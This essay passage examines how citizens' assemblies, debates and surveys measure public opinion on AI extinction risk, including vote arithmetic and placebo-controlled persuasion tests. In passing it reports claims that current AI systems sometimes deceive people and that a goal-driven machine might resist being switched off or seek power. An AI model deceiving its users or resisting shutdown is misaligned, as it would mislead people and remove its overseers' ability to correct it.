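### A Swiss assembly and a group of volunteers

Two deliberations in November 2025 show that how participants are selected and what they discuss can vary independently. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 completed a survey, and 177 of those respondents volunteered for four days of discussion. A weighted lottery then selected 40 volunteers to match the population on characteristics such as age, sex, education and politics.

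The weighting corrected some of the self-selection. People with a university degree made up 44% of those who answered the survey, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the assembly. But the weighting could not correct for an interest in AI that had led people to reply to the letter, since about nine in ten did not reply.

In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Yet loss of control was not among the assembly's five final issues, which were the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human creations, and responsible use. The participants chose these issues themselves, so nobody had ruled out loss of control in advance, and in their preamble they asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions autonomously. They may have considered the danger and judged other matters more urgent. The programme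 may also have influenced their choice, because a professor from the host institution gave the introductory talk, which covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs and Swiss initiatives. The assembly also proposed long-term public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient.

In an exit survey, 39 participants reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before the assembly. EPFL reports no control group. The assembly's main product was a set of 20 jointly agreed proposals.

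Project Save the World, which hosts discussions of global problems for its members, put extinction on the agenda of a five-week inquiry into AI. Fifteen people paid to join, and eight took part in the final session. Peace Magazine published the transcript of that session as *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The organisers acknowledged that they could not select participants by lottery.

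The moderator, Metta Spencer, first asked whether AI posed a serious threat to humanity and judged from the nods that everyone agreed. Later she explained at length why a machine with a goal might resist being switched off, and named several distinguished scientists who accept the argument. She said she was not arguing for that position, but the session included no expert to argue the other side. She also suggested a global citizens' assembly, though she said that as moderator she should not.

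Participants still disagreed about pausing AI development. Two thought a pause would fail because China or secret developers would continue, while two others wanted one despite that risk. The group's agreed text, Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026), calls a pause ideal but "unrealistic" and recommends a global assembly chosen by lot. These conclusions come from a small group of volunteers who studied the issue seriously, and are not an estimate of what the public would decide.

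### Designing a poll on extinction

A Deliberative Poll on this subject would need a random sample and could use the New Haven design. Half the groups would first discuss a proposal to halt the most advanced AI, and the other half would first discuss another AI issue, such as jobs. Everyone would answer the questionnaire before switching subjects. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on an evenly divided question would be about ±6 points. The organisers would also need a control group that stayed at home and didn't receive the briefing, because some participants may change their minds while reading it.

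Funding is a harder problem, because an AI company has an obvious interest in the result, and so does a group that campaigns for a ban. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose an assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. A Deliberative Poll could follow the same rule if a foundation that has taken no position on the issue paid for it.

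The questions should also require people to make trade-offs. In the first trials by Anthis and colleagues, AI agents representing simulated members of the public drafted policies in ordinary language. The agents agreed almost at once, so the researchers switched to a fixed budget in which more money for one priority meant less for another. Human participants might agree less readily, but they could still endorse a phrase such as "AI should be safe" without revealing what they would give up for it.

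### A briefing on halting superintelligence

Suppose the organisers choose this proposal: *Governments should agree to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task, until independent scientists agree that people can control it.* An outline of the briefing might read as follows.

| Question | Case for a halt | Case against a halt |
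|---|---|---|
| How serious is the danger? | Current systems sometimes deceive people, and their developers cannot fully understand or control them. | The faults of current systems are a poor guide to future ones, and developers may learn to correct them along the way. |
| What would people give up? | Less powerful AI would still bring many benefits. | Delay could cost the lives of people whom faster medical progress would have saved. |
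| Would rivals comply? | A shared slowdown is better for every country than a race that could ruin them all. | A country that stops may lose its lead to one that carries on. |
| Could inspectors detect cheating? | Training needs so much electricity that satellites could pick up the heat. | AI development is harder to detect than a nuclear weapons programme. |
| When would the halt end? | Scientists could lift it once they had reliable methods of control. | They may never agree, which would make a temporary halt permanent. |

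The argument about rivals draws on Landemore and Tang, who compare the race to a hunt in which everyone would rather catch a stag together but may chase a hare if they stop trusting the others. They argue that each side needs assurance that the others are complying, which requires verification and a witness they all trust. The same participant in the Project Save the World session made both claims about detection.

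Several decisions behind the briefing are open to dispute, even though giving each side a column makes it look balanced. The first is who counts as an expert. People who build advanced AI understand it best, but many of them would lose money from a halt. Researchers who have spent years warning about extinction have reputations to protect. Someone who understands neural networks may also know little about whether China would honour a treaty. It would be better to choose a separate panel for each row of the table than to stage one debate between optimists and pessimists. Specialists in arms control could then answer the questions about inspections, whatever they think about the danger.

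Another dispute is over how much weight to give minority views. If eight out of ten experts put the chance of extinction at 1% and the other two put it at 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 18.8%. A briefing that gave only the median would hide the two high estimates, while the mean alone is a figure that no expert holds. Giving both sides equal speaking time would make the group look evenly split, but dividing time in proportion to numbers would leave the two pessimists little chance to explain an unfamiliar argument. It is probably fairest to show all ten estimates and give each side enough time to explain its reasons, though the results would still depend on which ten experts the organisers asked.

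There is no obvious neutral baseline either, since a halt looks drastic beside today's policy but less so beside a strict licensing system. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. If a questionnaire offered only a halt or no halt, people with that view would have to pick an option they do not want. The organisers should include a slowdown and describe its drawbacks as carefully as those of the other two options.

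A question's wording can set a baseline less visibly. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if it is developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects good safeguards could agree and still oppose a halt. Labels matter as well. Improve the News' digest *Open Letter Calls for Superintelligence Development Ban* describes the case for a ban as "establishment-critical" and the case against it as "pro-establishment", which encourages readers to choose according to how they feel about the establishment.

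A board with members from both sides could settle some of these disputes. For the rest, the organisers could write two versions of the disputed passage and assign them to groups at random. Comparing the groups' conclusions would measure how much the public's considered opinion depends on who writes the briefing.

### Forecasts and preferences

The same questionnaire could include a question about the probability of extinction. The answers would measure what people believe after deliberating, not how great the danger is.

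If a representative sample learns about the issue and concludes that faster medical progress does not justify a 1% risk of extinction, governments have a democratic reason to listen, because the public would bear both the risk and the delay. But the sample's estimate that the risk is 1% would be a factual claim, which could be wrong even if the organisers drew the sample fairly and its members thought carefully.

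Averaging many people's estimates can cancel out individual mistakes, but it does nothing about mistakes they share. Suppose each person's estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the error in the average of n people is then:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If people's errors are independent, averaging the answers of 500 people reduces σ by about 96%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.25, averaging reduces σ by only half, and adding thousands more people would barely help. Participants in a Deliberative Poll are likely to share some errors because they read the same briefing and question the same experts. Deliberation could therefore make a typical participant better informed even if the group's size adds little accuracy.

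Researchers also cannot check the forecast properly. They can score weather forecasters, who make many predictions whose outcomes are soon known. Extinction is a single event, and people could record the outcome only if humanity survived. Suppose one group puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5%, another puts it at 50%, and humanity survives. The first group gave survival a probability of 0.95 and the second gave it 0.50, so the evidence favours the first by only 0.95/0.50, or 1.9 to 1. A single coin toss that lands heads provides slightly stronger evidence, 2 to 1, that the coin has two heads rather than being fair.

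Researchers could instead test participants on nearer events, such as whether an AI system will pass a particular exam within a year. Good results would show some skill at predicting AI progress, but would be much weaker evidence of skill at predicting whether people could control a superintelligence.

The extinction question is still worth asking because it helps explain policy preferences, although the connection is weaker than it appears. Someone who puts the risk at 20% may oppose a halt because they expect others to ignore the halt, leaving the risk at 19%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may support a halt because they expect it to cut the risk to 1%. The second person is less worried but expects the halt to reduce the risk by four times as many percentage points. A useful questionnaire would therefore ask for the probability of extinction with and without a halt, by the same date.

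### Acceptable risk and technical judgement

If forecasts are a weak point, they could be left to specialists. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Diagnosing a technical failure, by contrast, needs specialised knowledge and often a rapid answer, and the details may be too dangerous to share widely. Xiyue suggests that citizens set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency.

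There are good reasons for this division. Engineers have no special authority to decide what chance of disaster other people should accept, just as a surgeon can estimate the risk of an operation but the patient decides whether to have it. One member of the Project Save the World group said that even a 2% or 5% risk would be unacceptable, a judgement he could make without knowing the true figure.

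The reply is that estimating a risk and deciding whether it is acceptable are hard to separate in practice. A patient can rely on a surgeon's estimate, which draws on records of thousands of operations, but AI specialists disagree about the risk, and somebody has to decide whose estimate to use. How much risk is acceptable also depends on facts. A person might accept a 1% risk if AI would cure most cancers, but not if it would mainly produce better advertising. The same person might reject even a smaller risk if a five-year delay could remove it with few drawbacks. When the Project Save the World group moved from discussing whether the risk was acceptable to whether to pause, much of the disagreement was about forecasts, such as what China would do.

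A poll could partly separate how much risk people accept from how much risk they believe exists by asking conditional questions. Participants would say whether they would support a ten-year halt if the risk without it were 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, with the same stated benefits, costs and chance of success each time. The lowest risk at which a person supports the halt would indicate how much risk they accept. Governments could then compare the public's answers with whichever expert estimates they trusted.

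This would still require technical judgement, because the organisers would have to choose the benefits, costs and chance of success to state. Very small probabilities are also hard to think about, and some people may give nearly the same answer for 1 in 10,000 as for 1 in 100. The organisers could check for this by randomly giving some participants a different set of probabilities. If people's switching points followed the range they were given, their answers would reflect the questionnaire more than the risk they would accept.

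## The Munk Debate audience vote on AI as an existential threat, 2023

On 22 June 2023, a paying audience in Toronto heard both sides of the argument about AI extinction, a topic no Deliberative Poll has covered. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, asked the audience to vote before and after the event on the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat, a phrase that usually means a danger to humanity's survival. The debate sold out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Tickets for a 2018 debate in the series had cost up to $100, iNFOnews.ca reported, so the audience was heavily self-selected.

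Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, argued for the resolution. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. Each speaker had a six-minute opening and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of discussion and closing statements.

Von Wendt (2023), who admits a heavy bias towards Bengio and Tegmark, summarises the arguments in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Bengio and Tegmark said that AI more capable than people could arrive soon and might seek power or help malicious people, so the risk was too high to dismiss. LeCun accepted that such AI was possible but expected developers to keep it under control. Mitchell thought such AI was a long way off and that talk of extinction distracted from present harms.

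### A swing of three, four or six points

Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the resolution and 33% against. In a separate vote, 92% said they were open to changing their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to send their final votes by email.

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a swing of −3% and a win for the side arguing against the motion. The side that gains support wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. In this debate, the final vote was 64% for the motion and 36% against.

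Other reports give different swings. Von Wendt found 61% for and 39% against at the end of the video, a fall of six points. This was probably an early count, because the organisers later posted the 64% figure. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, says the opponents gained 4%. Rounding can explain the difference between three and four. If the vote against rose from 32.6% to 36.2%, the increase would round to four points, but the published totals of 33% and 36% would differ by three.

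A more serious mistake is to treat the three points as the share of the audience who changed their opinions, which the totals don't show. In its summary of an article in The Hub (2023), Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. The Hub's executive director, Rudyard Griffiths, also moderated the debate.

### Net and gross change

The net change is the difference between the totals before and after. The gross change is the number of people who switched, in either direction. Suppose an invented audience of 1,000 votes as the Toronto audience did, with 670 people for the resolution before the debate and 640 afterwards. All these flows produce that result:

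| Switched from for to against | Switched from against to for | Total who switched | Share of the "for" camp that switched | Share of the "against" camp that switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 4.5% | 0% |
| 59 | 29 | 88 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 130 | 100 | 230 | 19.4% | 30.3% |
| 360 | 330 | 690 | 53.7% | 100% |

A three-point fall is consistent with anything from 3% to 69% of the audience changing sides, although the upper limit, shown in the last row, is extremely implausible.

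Many audience members can switch sides in each direction even when the overall result barely changes. Intelligence Squared US, a debate series now called Open to Debate, has recorded how individuals switch since 2012, and *Winning a Debate* analyses 88 of its debates. In a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, support for the motion fell only from 57% to 56%, but 26% of its initial supporters had switched to opposing it and 44% of its initial opponents had switched to supporting it. Together these people made up about a quarter of the audience.

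Comparing the 3% swing with the 92% of the Toronto audience who said they could change their minds therefore does not show that hardly anyone did. The 92% may also be too high, since people who have paid to hear a debate may feel they ought to be open-minded.

### Why a majority tends to lose ground

The larger camp has more people to lose. Suppose two-thirds of an audience supports a motion and each side persuades 10% of the other's supporters. The majority loses 6.7 points and gains 3.3, so its share falls from 66.7% to 63.3%, although the two sides were equally persuasive. In general, if a share F starts out in favour and a proportion r of each camp switches, then:

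change in support = r(1 − F) − rF = −r(2F − 1)

The change is negative whenever F is above one half, and it grows with the size of the majority.

In Toronto, 67% of the audience initially supported the resolution. If 10% of each camp had switched sides, support would have fallen to 63.6%, which rounds to the official 64%. A fall of exactly three points requires 8.8% of each camp to switch, as in the second row of the table. If fewer than about 9% of the audience switched, LeCun and Mitchell won over a larger share of their opponents than Bengio and Tegmark did, and if more switched, the reverse is true. The organisers applied their rule correctly, but the result does not show which side was more persuasive.

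The same arithmetic could also explain the result of an earlier Munk Debate. In 2016, an audience of 3,000 voted on whether Donald Trump could make America great again, and support rose from 14% to 20%, according to Newswire.ca (2016). Griffiths credited the arguments of Trump's defenders. But support would also have risen six points if each side had persuaded 8.3% of the other's supporters.

Results from other debates suggest that the drift is real but not universal. The political scientist Lee Drutman examined 119 debates for Open to Debate's *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (2022) and found that popular positions tended to lose support and unpopular ones to gain it. The pattern was strongest on science and technology and much weaker on politics and economics. *Winning a Debate* reports that the side opposing the motion won six of the seven debates in which at least 60% of the audience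 initially supported the motion, but that debates that began with a large majority against the motion showed no obvious trend.

The economist Bryan Caplan criticised the voting rule after winning a debate under it. He points out in Econlib's *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* that a speaker whose position has no supporters at the start cannot lose.

Persuading an equal share of each camp may not be the right standard for a draw. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the economist Robin Hanson discussed the same drift, asked why a position with 90% support should not be able to convince nine people for every one it loses. If its arguments can't do that, perhaps it does not deserve the 90%. *Winning a Debate* raises the related difficulty that, under the equal-share standard, a series of evenly matched debates would push any audience towards a 50–50 split, whatever the merits of the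 question. The official rule, however, rewards a side for having more opponents to persuade. In six of the 88 debates, the side that won under this rule had persuaded a smaller share of both its opponents and the undecided.

If some of the audience had no real view and guessed both times, about equal numbers would switch in each direction and the totals would stay roughly the same. A real fall of three points would therefore need another cause, but the Toronto figures may not show a real fall.

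### Who cast the second vote

Munk Debates published totals, not individual changes, and held the second vote by email. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied. Because of attrition, the two totals may describe different groups.

A modest difference in response rates could produce the official result. If nobody in the invented audience of 670 supporters and 330 opponents changes their mind, but 50% of the supporters and 57% of the opponents reply to the email, the second vote will be 335 to 188, or 64% in favour. Opponents who thought their side had done well could easily have been that much keener to vote. Even if 500 people chosen at random had replied, chance alone could have moved the result by about four points in either direction.

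The true shift could also have been larger than the official one. Von Wendt counted the hands visible in the seats behind the stage during a show of hands and found almost a tie. This is weak evidence because those seats held only a small part of the audience and people could see how their neighbours voted.

The Soho Forum, a debating series in New York, counts only people who vote on its app both before and after a debate, so both results come from the same voters. Linking each person's two answers in Toronto would also have shown how many people there changed their answer in either direction.

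Linking cannot prevent tactical voting. An audience member who supports one side can vote for the other before the debate and then vote honestly afterwards, appearing to have been persuaded. In an audience of 1,000, 30 such people could create a three-point swing. *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* describes an online newsletter from one side of a Soho Forum debate that urged readers to do this. That side won by 2.43 points, and the forum labelled the result "open to question". Epstein, the forum's director, believes that tactical voters on the two sides usually cancel out, but he treats any margin below five points as a tie. Fourteen of the forum's first 60 debates had margins that small, as did the Toronto debate. There is no evidence that anyone voted tactically in Toronto.

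The Munk Debates had also announced a wrong result in November 2018, when Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, debated the writer David Frum on whether the future of Western politics was populist. The screen in the hall showed 57% in favour at the end, according to Global News' *Chanting protesters delay Toronto debate involving ex-Trump strategist Steve Bannon* (2018). The organisers corrected this to 28%, the same as before the debate, and declared a draw. Munk Debates' *The Rise of Populism Debate* (2018) explains that someone had displayed the result of an earlier vote on whether people were open to changing their minds. Griffiths told HuffPost Canada (2018) that the series was using electronic voting for the first time, having previously used paper ballots.

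The corrected result is also a counterexample to the drift towards an even split. If each side had persuaded 9% of the other's supporters, Bannon's side would have gained about four points. Either few people changed their minds or Frum, who began with the majority, was more persuasive.

### Whether audience votes reflect arguments

Staged debates can produce much larger swings than the Toronto debate did. Drutman found that the winning side gained an average of 10.3 percentage points among people who had taken a position, and the median gain was 15.3 points for debates on science and technology. Drutman suggests that audiences know less about these subjects and have fewer party positions to guide them.

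One of the largest swings came at an Intelligence Squared debate on AI in 2016. The share of the audience who distrusted AI rose from 30% to 59%, according to a report by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. But the motion was "Don't Trust the Promise of AI", and the report's writer, who was in the audience, recalled that the negative wording caused confusion. Some people may have first voted against the motion because they meant to vote against AI, and then corrected themselves. The writer also thought some might have voted tactically.

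Two studies of the Intelligence Squared series provide some evidence that the quality of a debate influences its result. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, analysed 108 debates and found that winners were more likely to take up points their opponents had raised, usually to challenge them. A model based on how ideas passed between the teams predicted the winner 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers assume that comparing votes before and after a debate separates persuasion from the audience's initial leaning. This is doubtful because a side that starts with a majority has more votes to lose and fewer to gain, and they did not test how well the initial vote alone would have predicted the winner.

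Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, correctly predicted the winner in 74% of 118 debates from the speakers' style and the estimated strength of their arguments. Human raters who did not know the results judged the winners' topics to be strong 44.4% of the time, compared with 30.1% for the losers' topics. Audience votes therefore seem to contain some information about the strength of arguments, although a three-point swing in one debate contains very little.

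Opinions measured just after a debate may not last or affect later behaviour. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) re-examines an earlier study of televised election debates, which had ruled out any effect on vote choice larger than half a percentage point. That result is a reason for caution about the Toronto vote, but it doesn't show that the debate had no effect, because choosing a candidate at the end of a long campaign is very different from judging an unfamiliar question about AI.

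### What equal time adds

Despite these weaknesses, a debate has some chance of revealing whether a claim is persuasive only when nobody answers it, which a survey after a one-sided talk cannot do. The Toronto audience heard two prominent researchers argue that AI is an existential threat, then heard two others contest this, with equal time for each opening statement. However, the audience did not deliberate in small groups or read balanced material beforehand.

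The final level of support is therefore more interesting than the swing. Nearly two-thirds of the people who cast a second vote still accepted the resolution after hearing it challenged. That suggests their concern could withstand at least one evening of opposing argument, but we can infer little from it about people who didn't buy a ticket or didn't reply to the email.

Von Wendt reports that Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. A yes-or-no vote cannot show where the audience stood between these two views. Someone who arrived thinking the chance of extinction was 50% and left thinking it was 5% could reasonably have voted for the resolution both times.

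## Online tests of AI extinction messages, with and without a placebo

Online surveys about AI extinction usually ask for a numerical estimate of the risk instead of the yes-or-no vote taken in Toronto. Researchers pay people to estimate the risk, show them a video, an article or a short argument, and then ask them to estimate it again. Most participants belong to an opt-in panel and take surveys on many subjects, so an interest in AI probably has less influence on who answers than it does at a ticketed debate.

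### A rise from 13.5% to 20.3%

In December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis ran ten of these surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival. Each survey had 50 participants from the United States or the Netherlands, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Everyone in a survey answered questions before and after reading the same article or watching the same video.

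Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. Across all 500 people, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

The test had no control group, so the message may not have caused the whole rise. The 13.5% is also a poor estimate of public opinion. When the Observatory posted its results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and well educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

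### Success by chance

The Observatory counted a participant's awareness as raised if the second estimate was higher than the first, and recorded no effect if the estimate stayed the same or fell. This scoring is one-sided because it groups participants whose estimates fell with those whose estimates did not change.

Suppose 90 people have no settled view of the risk and pick 5%, 10% or 15% at random whenever they are asked. They answer once, watch a film about gardening and answer again. On average, 30 of them will give a higher number the second time, 30 a lower one and 30 the same one. The group's average is about 10% both times, but under the Observatory's rule, the third of viewers who gave a higher number would count as people whose awareness of AI risk the film had raised.

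More generally, if a share s of people repeat their first answer exactly and the rest are equally likely to move up or down, then:

apparent success rate = (1 − s) / 2

If people can pick any number from 0 to 100, few will choose the same one twice, and the apparent success rate approaches 50%. The rule can also hide a message that backfires. If 30 of the 90 people moved up and the other 60 moved down, the success rate would still be a third.

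Another reader of the forum post suggested using the average change instead, and the Observatory replied that the full paper also did this. Chance affects the average much less because random increases and decreases cancel out. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone would shift the average of 500 people by more than 1.8 points only about one time in twenty. A rise of 6.8 points is therefore too large to be explained by chance.

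The Observatory also asked participants to rank the events they thought could cause extinction, and counted a success if they ranked AI higher the second time or named it for the first time. The success rate averaged 40% and ranged from 26% to 64% across the ten items. Random variation in answers can't explain that, because only about 7% of participants named AI beforehand, and few of the others would have added it by chance. But people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked what could cause extinction, so the measure may reflect their memory of the video rather than a belief that the danger is more likely.

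### The news items of 2023

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven news items and 350 Americans, again with 50 people per survey and no control group. Participants' average estimate of the probability of extinction rose after every item, by about 4 to 11 points. The largest rise followed an article in Time magazine by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Average concern, which participants rated from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

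The Observatory concluded that news outlets with better reputations have more influence. On the ranking measure, the success rate was 52% for an item from The Economist, 48% for items from CNBC and CNN and for Yudkowsky's article in Time, and about 30% for two items from Fox News. With 50 people per survey, however, the margin of error for the difference between two items is about ±19 points, so these gaps are close to what chance could produce. The extinction estimates also fit the Observatory's conclusion badly. The Fox News video raised the average estimate by about 8 points, as much as The Economist did, while a second article in Time raised it by only about 4. Items from the same outlet can evidently differ as much as items from different outlets.

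The two rounds show why the date of a survey matters. Before seeing any message, 6.9% of participants in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023 named AI as a possible cause of extinction. The Observatory attributes the increase to news coverage of ChatGPT, though the earlier round also included Dutch participants.

### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, including 500 in the main round. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the results. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one short argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

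Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking. It began as a casual attempt to see whether the public disliked the same arguments she and Young did. The results deserve attention mainly because the researchers varied things the Observatory kept fixed.

The early results surprised the researchers because many participants lowered their estimates after reading an argument that AI is dangerous, often while calling it fairly compelling. This was probably because a list of counterarguments appeared under each argument. When the researchers removed these lists, estimates rose slightly on average. The last column of the table shows the same answers scored with the Observatory's rule.

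| | Moved up | Moved down | No change | "Awareness raised" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With counterarguments (40 people) | 17.5% | 52.5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Main round, without counterarguments (500 people) | 20% | 15% | 65% | 20% |

Under the rule, a round in which people moved down three times as often as up scores almost the same as one in which they moved up slightly more often than down.

With counterarguments, 21 people moved down and 7 moved up. If both directions had been equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The main round's result is less clear, with 100 people moving up and 75 down. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and the average estimate rose by only about 1.3 points.

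The reversal suggests that people's reactions to a one-sided message can be a poor predictor of what they would think after hearing a reply. But only 40 people saw the counterarguments, and the researchers compared different rounds instead of assigning the counterarguments at random. A reader of the post suggested adding a response to each counterargument, since people may be reacting to the mere existence of an objection. If people usually side with whichever argument they read last, neither version of the survey measures considered opinion.

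### What the placebo can show

One of the eleven arguments was a placebo. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it contained only the claim that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

A control group that sees no message can reveal a testing effect, since its members also answer the question twice. But they aren't told that they are about to read an argument about a threat to humanity, so they feel less pressure to raise their estimates. A placebo accounts for this pressure too. Participants who read the placebo argument about music had the same introduction and follow-up questions as everyone else. If their estimates had changed as much as the others', the content of the real arguments would have added nothing. The difference in differences between a real argument and the placebo therefore measures the effect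 of the argument's content.

The music argument ranked third from last at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments. It was also the third most compelling of the eleven. Grace thinks this undermines the idea that people can recognise an argument as better than random noise.

The placebo result may be weaker evidence against the real arguments than it looks, because the groups were small. If the researchers divided the arguments equally, about 45 people read each one. Assuming that individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error for each argument's average would be about ±3 points, more than twice the average rise of 1.3, so much of the ranking could be due to chance. The placebo may also have had some effect, since the thought of AI taking over a creative art could worry some people. The survey therefore doesn't show whether the real arguments worked better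 than the placebo.

An appeal to expert opinion did worst of the arguments. It stated that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. A reader plausibly suggested that it did badly because participants' own estimates were often higher, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, so many of those persuaded by the argument would have had to lower their estimates.

### Sliders, buttons and text boxes

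AI Impacts had some participants type a number, while others moved a slider or clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. People using a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions. Grace attributes this to the difficulty of returning a slider to exactly the same place without remembering the number. Many of these changes may therefore be accidental, and a scoring method that counts only changes in one direction would count half of them as successes.

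The format also affected the first estimates, which were substantially lower among people who used buttons. Young suggests that offering "less than 1%" and "1–5%" as options made low answers seem more acceptable. The researchers also had to convert each range into a single number, and they used something like the geometric mean, which turns 5–25% into about 11% instead of the midpoint, 15%.

This makes it risky to compare estimates from different surveys. The Observatory's participants started at 13.5% and AI Impacts' participants at 24%, but the Observatory's estimated the risk within a century, while AI Impacts' assumed that humanity would develop very advanced AI and counted disempowerment as well as extinction. Either difference could affect the estimates more than any difference between the people. Comparing the Observatory's rise of 6.8 points with the rise of 1.3 also doesn't show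 what the Observatory would have found with a control group. Its participants spent longer on more vivid material, and the 1.3 points are a before-and-after change, without the placebo group's change subtracted.

Some answers are hard to interpret in any format. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%, and wrote a comment that explained neither the rating nor the change.

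### Asking twice and pleasing the researcher

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, describe three ways that asking a question before a message, as well as after it, might distort the second answer. The first question might prime people to look for anything relevant in the message. It might make them want to appear consistent, which would keep the second answer close to the first. Or it might reveal what the researchers are studying and create a demand effect.

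To measure the overall result, they repeated six political experiments with 13,163 people, asking the question both before and after in some versions and only after in others. Asking it twice made the estimated effects slightly smaller. On this evidence, people's wish to be consistent may affect their answers a little more than their wish to please.

That does not justify running a survey without a control group. Jordan and colleagues compared answers to contrasting messages or questions, so any effect of repetition on both sets of answers cancelled out. In the Observatory's surveys, that effect would remain in the result. Jordan and colleagues recommend using a comparison as well as asking before and after, because the first answers remove much of the noise. To reliably detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, an experiment that asks only afterwards needs about 1,000 people,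 according to an earlier study they cite, while one that asks twice needs between 200 and 600.

The best evidence on demand effects comes from studies that deliberately provoke them. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. Their answers supported the hypothesis no more than other participants' did. A 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis increased the effect in one experiment by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon's online labour market, but had no detectable influence on members of a commercial survey panel. Mummolo and Peterson estimate that, on pessimistic assumptions, participants who guess the purpose for themselves might inflate a typical effect by two or three points, from about 18 to 21.

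de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, reach a similar conclusion for 11 standard tasks in behavioural economics. By telling participants what to aim for, they estimated limits on the demand effect that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. If extinction estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be 2.6 points, more than a third of the Observatory's rise but well short of all of it.

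These findings are more reassuring about randomised experiments than about surveys that show everyone the same message. Participants in Mummolo and Peterson's experiments mostly saw one version of the material and had to work out what the other was. Without help, only 33% picked the correct hypothesis from a list. The hypothesis is much easier to guess for someone who estimates the chance of extinction, watches a video about extinction and then sees the same question again.

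The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses another possible explanation for weak demand effects, which is that participants don't follow the study closely enough to try to please researchers. Mummolo and Peterson's data give this some support, since many people could not identify the hypothesis minutes after reading it. If this is right, people who do pay attention may be more susceptible to demand effects, which matters at a live event such as the one in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

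### Randomised experiments since 2025

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest randomised test of extinction messages. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments on Prolific in 2024, with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw no headlines.

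The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, and the answer format affected the result. On the longer scale, the effect was 0.31 points, which is about 3% of the distance from one end to the other, compared with 6% or 7% on the shorter scale. It was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

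The effects of these few headlines are small but believable. Because the control group read nothing, the experiments can't separate the effect of the headlines' content from the effect of reading anything about AI and danger. They also measured beliefs about AI's capability rather than about the chance that extinction will happen. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to find out whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, and they found no consistent evidence that it does.

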